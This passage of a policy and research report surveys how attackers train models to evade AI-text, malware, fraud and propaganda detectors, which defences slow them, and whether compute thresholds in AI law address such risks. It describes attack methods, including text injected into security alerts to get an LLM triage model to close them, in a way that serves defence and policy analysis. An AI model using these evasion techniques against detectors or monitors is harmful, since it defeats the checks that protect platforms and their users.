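Much of this gain came from flagging more text in general. The share of human essays wrongly flagged rose from 0.27% to 3.4%. When the researchers set both detectors to flag 5% of human essays, the first caught 95.7% of the humanized text and the second 98.3%. This improvement is still useful, since it cuts the misses by more than half, but it is much smaller than the jump from 73% to 97%.

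The researchers then trained a new humanizer against the second detector, which still caught 93% of the humanizer's output at the default threshold. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the attack by Nicks and colleagues, but it was weaker because the humanizer learned from a fixed set of rewrites by existing tools that had got past the detector. It did not produce its own attempts and learn from how the detector classified them. The attack also did badly on quality, as a judge model preferred the humanizer's text to the original only 14% of the time.

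Later tests by other researchers suggest where retraining leaves gaps. Masrour and colleagues left base models out of the training data, on the grounds that few people use them and their text is worse. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that Pangram often classified base-model text as human. Masrour and colleagues also left out the lowest-quality humanizers, because including them raised false positives to 6%. One of these, Undetectable AI, got at least 96% of abstracts past Pangram in the test by Karr and colleagues. Pangram's product has changed since the 2025 study, so these overlaps may be coincidences, but they are what one would expect if retraining protects mainly against attacks similar to those in the training data.

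Tian and Rizoiu measured this more directly with their simulated propaganda accounts. They trained one detector on archived campaigns only, one against a single kind of adaptive account, and one against ten kinds of simulated account. In the scores below, the maximum is 1 and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector's training | Archived campaigns | Accounts that started by imitating real ones | Accounts that started by evading a fixed detector |
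|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Against accounts that started by imitating real ones | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Against ten kinds of account | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Training the detector against one kind of attacker made it much better at catching that kind but barely helped against the other. Training it against all ten attackers helped against both kinds, but then neither could show how it would handle new attackers. The researchers therefore froze this detector and trained new attackers against it. These got past it 18% to 23% of the time, not much more than the 15% average for the attackers it had trained on. On real campaigns by states missing from its training data, the detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the one trained only on archives. So training against varied attacks seems to give some protection against new ones, at least when the new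 attackers can change only the same things (the emotion, type and timing of posts).

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining as a defense for Android malware detectors. Training a detector on the paper's new attack cut the success of two attacks to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. Training it on an older attack left it more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection weakened as the researchers gave the attacker ways of modifying programs that the defender had not used in training.

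They also found that retraining a detector on recent malware restored accuracy it had lost as apps changed over the years, but weakened its resistance to evasion. An operator who updates a classifier to keep it accurate could therefore make an old attack work again. McFadden and colleagues avoided this by combining the two kinds of training.

If both sides keep retraining, the attacker's success rate seems to fall slowly. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a program that disguises internet traffic to get past a censor's classifier. In each round, the researchers trained a new disguise against the current classifier, then trained a new classifier with examples of that disguise. Every method they tried succeeded less often each round, but the retrained program still got some traffic past a classifier trained on its previous output. The defender received representative samples of the attack in every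 round, so it was in a better position than a mail provider that doesn't know which messages it missed.

### Writing style and the amount of text

A defender can also change what the detector measures. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) do this in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (earlier titled *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*), a reply to Nicks and colleagues. Their detector uses a neural network trained to give texts by the same author similar lists of numbers, whatever the topic. It compares a new text with 100 examples of AI writing and flags it if the style is close.

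They tuned three open-weight models the way Nicks and colleagues did, then tested them on Reddit comments. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Tuned against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Detector comparing meaning | Detector comparing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| The style detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

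Tuning against Fast-DetectGPT made that detector and its relative, Binoculars, ineffective, but had little effect on the style detector. Even tuning directly against the style detector barely helped the attacker. The researchers' explanation is that there is no single human style to move towards, so a model that learns only to look less like a machine doesn't end up writing like any actual person.

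The style detector had an advantage in this test because its 100 examples came from the original version of the model the attacker had tuned. A real defender would usually have to guess which model that was. But the examples alone don't explain the result, since the detector that compared meaning had the same examples and did poorly. The researchers also report that the style detector stayed robust with examples from other models.

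The researchers then defeated their own detector with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, trained to imitate a particular human author given samples of that person's writing. Training took 27 hours on eight A100 chips, less than half the chip-hours of Avery's run and on an older chip. None of the nine detectors they tried could reliably catch the rewriter's output from a single text. The rewrites scored an average of 0.85 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the original, about the same as DIPPER's.

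*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) also describes models tuned to shift their writing style. Detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points of performance on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. One detector, MAGE, had caught 99% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, but caught less than 20% after the tuning. Detecting style is therefore not a permanent defence, though getting past a detector like the one Rivera Soto and colleagues used requires an attack designed to target style.

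Giving the detector more text helps even against that attack. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over several texts from the same source. Five Reddit comments were enough to detect a model tuned in the ordinary way, while their own rewriter evaded detection up to about 50. On blog posts, which it had not been trained on, the rewriter also became detectable after five.

Averaging reduces random variation but not a consistent difference. Suppose human texts score 0 on average and the attacker's texts score 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $N$ independent texts leaves the gap at 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation of the average to $1/\sqrt N$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

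| Number of texts | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 75% |

As Rivera Soto and colleagues point out, schools and platforms often already have many texts by the same person. Pooling them works best against an account that posts only AI text. If a student uses AI for one essay in ten, the average gap in the example falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and even 100 essays would hardly reveal it. A platform that waits for 50 posts before judging an account also lets those posts through in the meantime.

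### Hiding scores

If an operator returns only a verdict and no score, the attacker can't rank the blocked attempts. But honest users lose the score too. A teacher who sees only "AI-written" can't tell a borderline case from a clear one, and a company that relies on OpenAI's moderation scores could no longer choose its own threshold.

Hiding a detector's scores doesn't stop a capable attacker. The attack by McFadden and colleagues received only verdicts from its targets and used scores from a surrogate that the attacker had trained on different data. It still succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven malware detectors. A modification strategy trained on one detector also succeeded against other detectors 82% more often than the finished programs that had fooled the first one did, so blocking captured programs would not be enough.

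Some operators could also hide the verdict by accepting a message and then not delivering it, without telling the sender. This would make training on the results very hard unless the attacker also controlled an inbox behind the filter. However, honest senders would never find out that the filter had wrongly blocked their messages.

### Limiting and linking queries

A query limit matters most when the classifier also changes. Nicks and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries to make a clear difference against OpenAI's old detector. With a limit of 100 a day, one account would need 100 days, by which time a defender who retrains monthly would have changed the classifier three times. But ten accounts would finish in ten days, leaving the attacker 20 days to use the result before the next retraining. A limit per account therefore gives little protection unless the operator can tell which accounts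 belong to the same person.

Even a few attempts can help an attacker. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of a language model that sorts security alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. Without any interference, the model wrongly closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks. For the other 27, a second model added text to the alert to try to get it closed, and received only the verdict. The second model succeeded in 22% of these cases on the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts.

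A limit of one attempt would have stopped more than half of those successes, though the percentages are rough because there were only 27 cases. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, about 86% of the alerts would have been closed within eight attempts. The actual share was lower, which suggests that some alerts were hard to get closed and that more attempts would have brought diminishing returns.

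The paper adds that repeated probing is conspicuous and that defenders can look for it. An operator has to keep records and link them, for example through a shared payment card or device, which reduces honest users' privacy. Some honest users also behave a lot like attackers. A lecturer who checks 300 essays in an evening, or a customer who keeps retrying a declined card, may run into limits meant for attackers.

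Query limits don't hinder an attacker who trains entirely on a surrogate. *StealthRL*'s rewriter evaded detectors including MAGE, which it never queried, and *NetGuise* makes no queries when it disguises traffic. Limits will probably push some attackers towards this approach, which makes their success less certain but also hides their preparations from the operator.

### Randomising decisions

Random decisions make the attacker's training signal less reliable. The simplest version reverses each verdict with probability $\varepsilon$. If a share $q$ of the attacker's outputs would normally pass, the attacker now observes a pass rate of

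$$q'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

Any difference between two ways of writing shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, and the number of queries needed to notice a small difference grows by

$$\frac{q'(1-q')}{q(1-q)\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

Suppose 5% of outputs pass. Reversing 10% of verdicts roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, which might be useful if the operator also limits queries. But it also blocks about one legitimate message in ten, which no mail provider would accept. Reversing 1% of verdicts raises the number of queries by only about a fifth and would still double a 1% false-positive rate.

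Random thresholds, which are recommended in work on game models, are a better idea because they affect only inputs with borderline scores. However, an honest user might submit the same essay twice and get different results. There seems to be little published evidence on how much a random threshold would slow down someone tuning a language model.

### Signals the attacker does not control

Better wording can't change how old an account is or where a payment comes from. Suppose a text filter lets through 28% of an attacker's messages and a separate check on the sender lets through 20%. If the two are independent and a message must pass both, 5.6% get through. If the attacker then trains until every message passes the text filter, 20% get through, and further training on the text can't raise that. Adding the second check also increases false alarms. If each check blocks 1% of honest messages,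 the two together block almost 2%.

Adding signals helps only if the classifier relies on them. In Lunghi and colleagues' fraud experiments, hidden payment histories protected the random forest but not the neural network.

On propaganda campaigns by unfamiliar states, a detector that read only the posts scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while one that also used connections between accounts scored 0.79. Against the simulated accounts that had started by evading a fixed detector, the scores were 0.26 and 0.60. However, Tian and Rizoiu's attackers could not directly rearrange those connections. Real operators could try to make their accounts look less coordinated, though this might make the accounts less useful.

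*MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) detects phishing by combining separate judgements of an email's text, links and sender information. The system also trained on reworded emails meant to expose its weaknesses. It missed 0.2% of phishing emails in public datasets but wrongly flagged 2.7% of legitimate ones, which is far too many for an ordinary inbox. These figures don't separate the benefit of the extra signals from that of the training. Attackers also control some of these signals. They can register a domain and configure it to pass the standard sender checks, but they can't give it years of normal use.

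Human readers can serve as an extra check when there are few enough texts to read. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes a test in which a model wrote articles using a guide to the signs that expert readers look for, so that it could avoid them. Many automatic detectors did considerably worse on these articles, but the experts as a group were not fooled. A university could ask experts to read a disputed essay, but not every essay, and no platform could have them read billions of posts.

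Signals such as account history are hardest on newcomers. A new customer with a new phone has no more history than a criminal with a new account, so a strict system will delay or reject both. Criminals can get around this by taking over an account that already has a good history, an option most newcomers don't have.

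## What the evidence means for threat models that rank risk by model scale

Only the operator of a classifier can put these defences in place, but laws written for advanced AI mostly regulate the developers of very large models. These laws rest on a threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how) in which the gravest harms require the most capable models, and the number of computing operations used in training is an early, measurable sign of capability.

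*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a US law journal, sets out the case for this approach. Language models predictably make fewer errors as developers train them with more operations. Some abilities appear suddenly, though. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training reached about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, when accuracy jumped. A developer can estimate the number of operations before a model exists to be tested, and an inspector can check the number afterwards. The largest training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. The article recommends such a threshold only as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

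Ranking risk by model scale assumes that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. Cohere, which develops language models itself, disputed both assumptions in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), pointing out that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion, and that risk also depends on how people use a model. Attacks on fixed classifiers also cast doubt on both assumptions. Avery's malware model beat a general model about 100 times its size at one task. Lunghi and colleagues got payments past a fraud detector using a decision policy that has at most 140,000 parameters and no general abilities.

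### Where the legal lines are

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission uses a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, to help decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

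People who retrain someone else's model can become its provider, with legal duties of their own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also base this on compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the retraining must use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which excludes most fine-tuning. If the original figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields.

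California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives their shared threshold as $10^{26}$ operations. The table compares each threshold with Avery's training run, which took at most $2\times10^{21}$ operations.

| Rule | Operations | Multiple of Avery's run |
|---|---|---|
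| EU, retraining an ordinary general-purpose model of unknown compute | 3.3×10²² | 17 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 50 |
| EU, retraining a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 50,000 |

Counting the original training as well makes little difference. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example took about $4.2\times10^{23}$ operations, about one twenty-fourth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. An attacker modifying that model would become a provider only after using a third of its original training compute, or $1.4\times10^{23}$ operations. That would take about $95,000 in chip spending, 70 times what Avery spent. Someone planning a crime is also unlikely to file the paperwork required of providers.

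Federal law could still change this. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also uses the $10^{26}$ threshold and applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals that were before Congress by early December: the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; a revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards; and the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but this probably wouldn't cover a criminal who downloads a model and retrains it on purpose.

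Some of the political pressure is for higher thresholds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a bill that Anthropic had drafted with a threshold of $10^{25}$. Sacks thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that protections for large models leave serious gaps for small ones. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated the computing needed to generate the material for four campaigns: a botnet posting political messages, phishing emails to a company's staff, phone scams with cloned voices, and fake nude images for blackmail. Each is based on real events. The botnet, for example, writes 50,000 to 100,000 short posts in 15 to 30 days, about the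 scale of a network that tweeted about Brexit.

Puri measured how much work one graphics chip does to produce a post, an image or a few seconds of speech, then simulated each campaign many times with different model sizes and amounts of material. In most of the simulations, a single V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or a high-end Apple computer was enough. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

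The simulations assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters write well enough to do the harm. Puri acknowledges that this is not fully proven but expects it to become true soon if it isn't already. The model size needed to average 35% on six standard benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. But developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, so usefulness may not have improved as fast.

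The simulations also leave out the defences. No platform closes the botnet's accounts, and the phisher already controls the company email accounts that the scam needs. Puri therefore shows that the material is cheap to write, but writing is only part of a campaign's cost.

Training a model to get past a filter would add a lot of computing. Training MASH took at most about $4\times10^{18}$ operations for one kind of text. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so Puri's largest botnet (100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model) would need about $6\times10^{17}$ operations. Training the evader could therefore use up to about seven times as much computing as writing all the posts. But a gaming card was enough to train MASH, so Puri's conclusion that attackers can afford the hardware still holds.

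### Would lower thresholds help?

Puri opposes simply lowering the limits on compute, arguing that five ordinary business and research workloads each need more compute than any of the campaigns. That claim is too strong. The table compares Puri's estimates for the workloads with totals for the two text campaigns, calculated from the paper's ranges for posts, tokens and model sizes using the same rule of two operations per parameter.

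| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 staff | 100 to 1,000 |
| Phishing campaign | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Botnet | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation system | 1 million to 10 million |

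Only the recommendation system clearly needs more computation than both campaigns. Puri's figure of 800,000 tokens for email screening is also too low, because 1,000 staff with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million tokens. Correcting it raises the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still no more than the figure for the smallest botnet.

Puri's policy conclusion is better supported than the claim it rests on. Harmful and legitimate workloads overlap, and there are far more legitimate users, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would mostly stop legitimate users. A compute threshold is a single-feature classifier, and it has the same false positive problem as a fraud detector when bad inputs are rare.

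These figures are mostly for running models, while the EU and state laws count training compute, where the overlap is at least as bad. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the EU's $10^{23}$ threshold, with another 126 possibly above it. Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to that level would cover all of them and still miss Avery's run, which used a fiftieth of that compute. Regulators would need a threshold of $4\times10^{18}$ operations to cover MASH's run, and one H100 chip can perform that many in a little over an hour.

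### Gains that come after the base model

A regulator could instead ask the developer of the original model to predict how others will use it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this is becoming harder. They call rules based on a model's measured abilities "model-level governance", and list three ways those abilities can grow without a better base model. Users can give the model more computing time per answer. They can add tools or fine-tune it for a narrow purpose. They can also combine it with something the developer never had, such as classified data.

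Training against a fixed classifier belongs to the second group. It may also belong to the third if the attacker has a private copy of a bank's fraud detector. Before release, the developer would have to guess which classifiers people will attack, and some of those may not exist yet. If the parameters are public, the developer can't withdraw the model.

Such gains can be expressed as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that many improvements made after training are equivalent to a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A twentyfold gain would bring the 7-billion-parameter model from $4.2\times10^{23}$ to the equivalent of $8.4\times10^{24}$, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data was equivalent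 to a thousandfold increase, which would put the same model above every threshold in the table of legal rules. But these gains apply to particular tasks, so a model with a thousandfold gain at evading one scanner may be no better at anything else.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that the base model still sets the limits. They concede that many well-known demonstrations, including Google's Big Sleep system for finding software flaws, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as freely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the largest models still produce the best results.

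The experiments on classifiers support both sides of this exchange. Avery's base model could occasionally write working malware before the training, which might have had nothing to amplify in a weaker model. In Jian and colleagues' moderation benchmark, replacing DeepSeek's model with a 32-billion-parameter one as the rewriter removed nearly all of the attack's advantage. But both Avery's base model and DeepSeek's model were free to download.

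Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators moved some responsibility from model developers to companies further down the chain. Their proposal is more modest than that motive might suggest, because they would keep model-level rules and add others. They don't estimate how much harm the extra abilities would cause, so the paper gives a reason to prepare other rules but no basis for deciding how much to spend on them.

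### What compute thresholds are meant to catch

The state laws that set a threshold at $10^{26}$ operations concern catastrophic risks, meaning deaths, serious injuries or major property damage. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* considers a lower general threshold unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks. By that standard, most of the evasion in these studies, such as students disguising essays, is outside the laws' purpose, so missing it doesn't mean the laws have failed.

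Some dangerous abilities do come with stronger models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company should be harder to break into.

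Training can't reinforce successful intrusions if the model never completes one. An attacker could reward partial progress instead, but that takes far more work than scoring essays with a detector. This is good evidence for watching the newest models closely, but weaker evidence for choosing which models to watch by the number of operations used to train them, because better data or training methods may explain why newer models have improved.

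Early scrutiny also gives defenders time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, in about three and a half years, an ability that needs $10^{25}$ operations today would need $4.2\times10^{23}$, the amount in the 7-billion-parameter example. If algorithms improve twice as fast, this would take about 21 months. Both estimates assume that the gains carry over to models small enough for an attacker to run. Defenders could use that time to prepare if someone tells them what the large model can do.

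The article accepts that small models can be dangerous in some fields. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, and it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules within six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, therefore set a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times below its general threshold. Nobody could set a similar threshold for classifier evasion, because the training runs are so small and look like ordinary fine-tuning.

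### Other ways to rank the risk

A simple estimate of the harm from an attack is

$$H=N\,p\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance that each succeeds and $h$ is the harm done by one success. Ranking by severity looks only at $h$, and model scale serves mainly as a rough guide to it. Attacker access affects $N$, since few people can make attempts if each needs a stolen card. The cost of a success depends on $p$ and on the price of an attempt. A fast defence limits how long the attacker can keep going at the same success rate.

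The table applies these rankings to three targets, with figures from the experiments where there are any.

| Ranked by | AI-text detector | Payment-fraud system | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Low (139 million to 7 billion parameters) | Very low (at most 140,000 parameters) | High (GPT-6 Astra succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol did not) |
| Severity of one success | Low | Low (about $25) | High |
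| Attacker access | Easy where queries are on sale | Hard, because failures use up cards | Hard, because it takes a way in and a model without safeguards |
| Cost per success | About 1 cent | 0.03 to 2.6 stolen cards | About $168 in the test, for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Speed of defence | Often weeks or months | Daily at the fastest | Depends on whether anyone is watching |

(The 1 cent spreads the $160 estimate for StealthRL's training over the 14,656 texts in its test. The card figures come from Lunghi and colleagues' two fraud systems, with the payment histories hidden.)

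For text detectors, access and cost matter most. A university that ranked threats only by how capable a model must be to do serious damage would put disguising AI-written essays near the bottom and might never test its detector. If it ranked threats by access, the same attack would be near the top. But an easy attack can still be a minor risk, and the most serious harm from a text detector may be a false accusation, which can happen without an attacker.

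Payment fraud losses can add up to a large total even when each one is small. Puri cites FBI figures of $2.9 billion in 2023 for scams that use business email to request payments, though the total doesn't show how much involved AI. Cost per success is the most useful ranking for a fraud team because it can differ between two systems even when the attacking model's size is the same. The same tiny policy used about 80 times as many cards per success against one of Lunghi and colleagues' detectors as against the other.

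An intrusion that cost a company $46 million would do as much damage as more than 1.8 million fraudulent payments of $25. Ranking these risks by model scale gives the same order as ranking them by severity, but that isn't always true. In one of the cases behind Puri's simulations, the network equipment company Ubiquiti lost $46 million in 2015 when employees received emails from people impersonating their colleagues, which didn't require a frontier model.

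A small model can also make a large one more dangerous. Suppose a general model can complete all the other stages of an intrusion half the time, but gets its malware past a scanner only 1% of the time. The whole attack then works in 0.5% of attempts. Using a specialist like Avery's for that stage, with its 8% success rate, raises this to 4%. If the general model can't complete the other stages, the specialist adds nothing. The specialist would get a low score in both cases if the two models were rated separately, so a threat model has to include combinations.

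Ranking by scale has one practical advantage over ranking by severity or cost per success: a regulator can do it before anyone has attacked anything. Severity is a matter of judgement, and measuring cost per success requires an experiment for each target. A government could reasonably start with scale when choosing which new models to examine first, but ranking by scale makes less sense for a bank deciding which fraud detector to buy.

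### Rules that don't depend on model size

Legislators could place duties on the companies that run classifiers. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists a pending federal bill that would require procedures to verify advertisers' identities, detect fraudulent adverts and let users report them. Such duties apply whether the attacker used a small model, a large one or none, and they fall on companies that a regulator can find.

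Such a rule could easily do damage if it counted only the fraud that the classifier misses. The easiest way to catch more fraud is to lower the threshold, which also blocks more legitimate payments. A sensible rule would cover both kinds of error. Smaller operators may also lack the money or staff to comply, a problem that Puri raises about defensive AI in general.

Adaptive testing would show operators how their classifier performs against someone who trains on its responses. Ordinary tests can miss this completely, as they did with Lunghi and colleagues' two fraud detectors. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and the same question applies to classifiers. A buyer could ask a vendor for the detection rate after an attacker has spent, say, $2,000 and one week.

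A test like that needs expensive specialists, though the chips are cheap. A large vendor could easily afford Avery's three months of work, but a university would have to share the cost with others or rely on the vendor's own results. Testers would also have to secure the working attack they end up with. A good result covers only the attacks they tried.

State laws place the duty to report incidents mainly on model developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy. The operator of the targeted classifier is more likely to notice an attack, for instance because users report a wave of scam messages that all passed the filter.

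Reports from operators would also make the lack of known criminal cases more informative, because few attacks would otherwise become public. Operators can't report attacks they don't recognise, though, and a detailed public report could help other attackers. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but other operators would stay uninformed unless the regulator warned them.

Entity-based rules apply to organisations according to their size or activities, whatever the size of a particular model. The Great American AI Act combines this approach with a compute threshold, and its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reports. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, also sets requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).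 Goemans and colleagues see entity-based rules as a foundation, because a company that manages risk well should also examine new tools and uses of its models. They admit that the approach works poorly for open-weight models and can become a formality.

An attacker with $1,350 to spend is far below any of these revenue thresholds. Entity-based rules would do more against evasion if they covered large operators of classifiers, such as payment companies and social networks, as well as large developers. A fairly small number of these operators run most of the classifiers that attackers might target.

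Cloud companies could watch for suspicious training instead. Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities and automatically monitoring how they use rented chips, but doubt that misuse would stand out enough. Renting eight chips for 69 hours is not unusual. Inspecting what customers run would reveal more, but it raises legal and privacy problems, and cloud companies can't monitor training on a gaming card at home.

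Resilience means limiting the damage once something gets through. Puri proposes public education about AI deception and stronger safeguards around the materials an attack needs. To guard against fake invoices, a company can phone a known number before paying into a new bank account. A university can ask a student to explain an essay in person. Neither check depends on detecting AI, so training a model against a classifier doesn't help an attacker get past it. Both take staff time, and an honest student may struggle to explain their own work under pressure.
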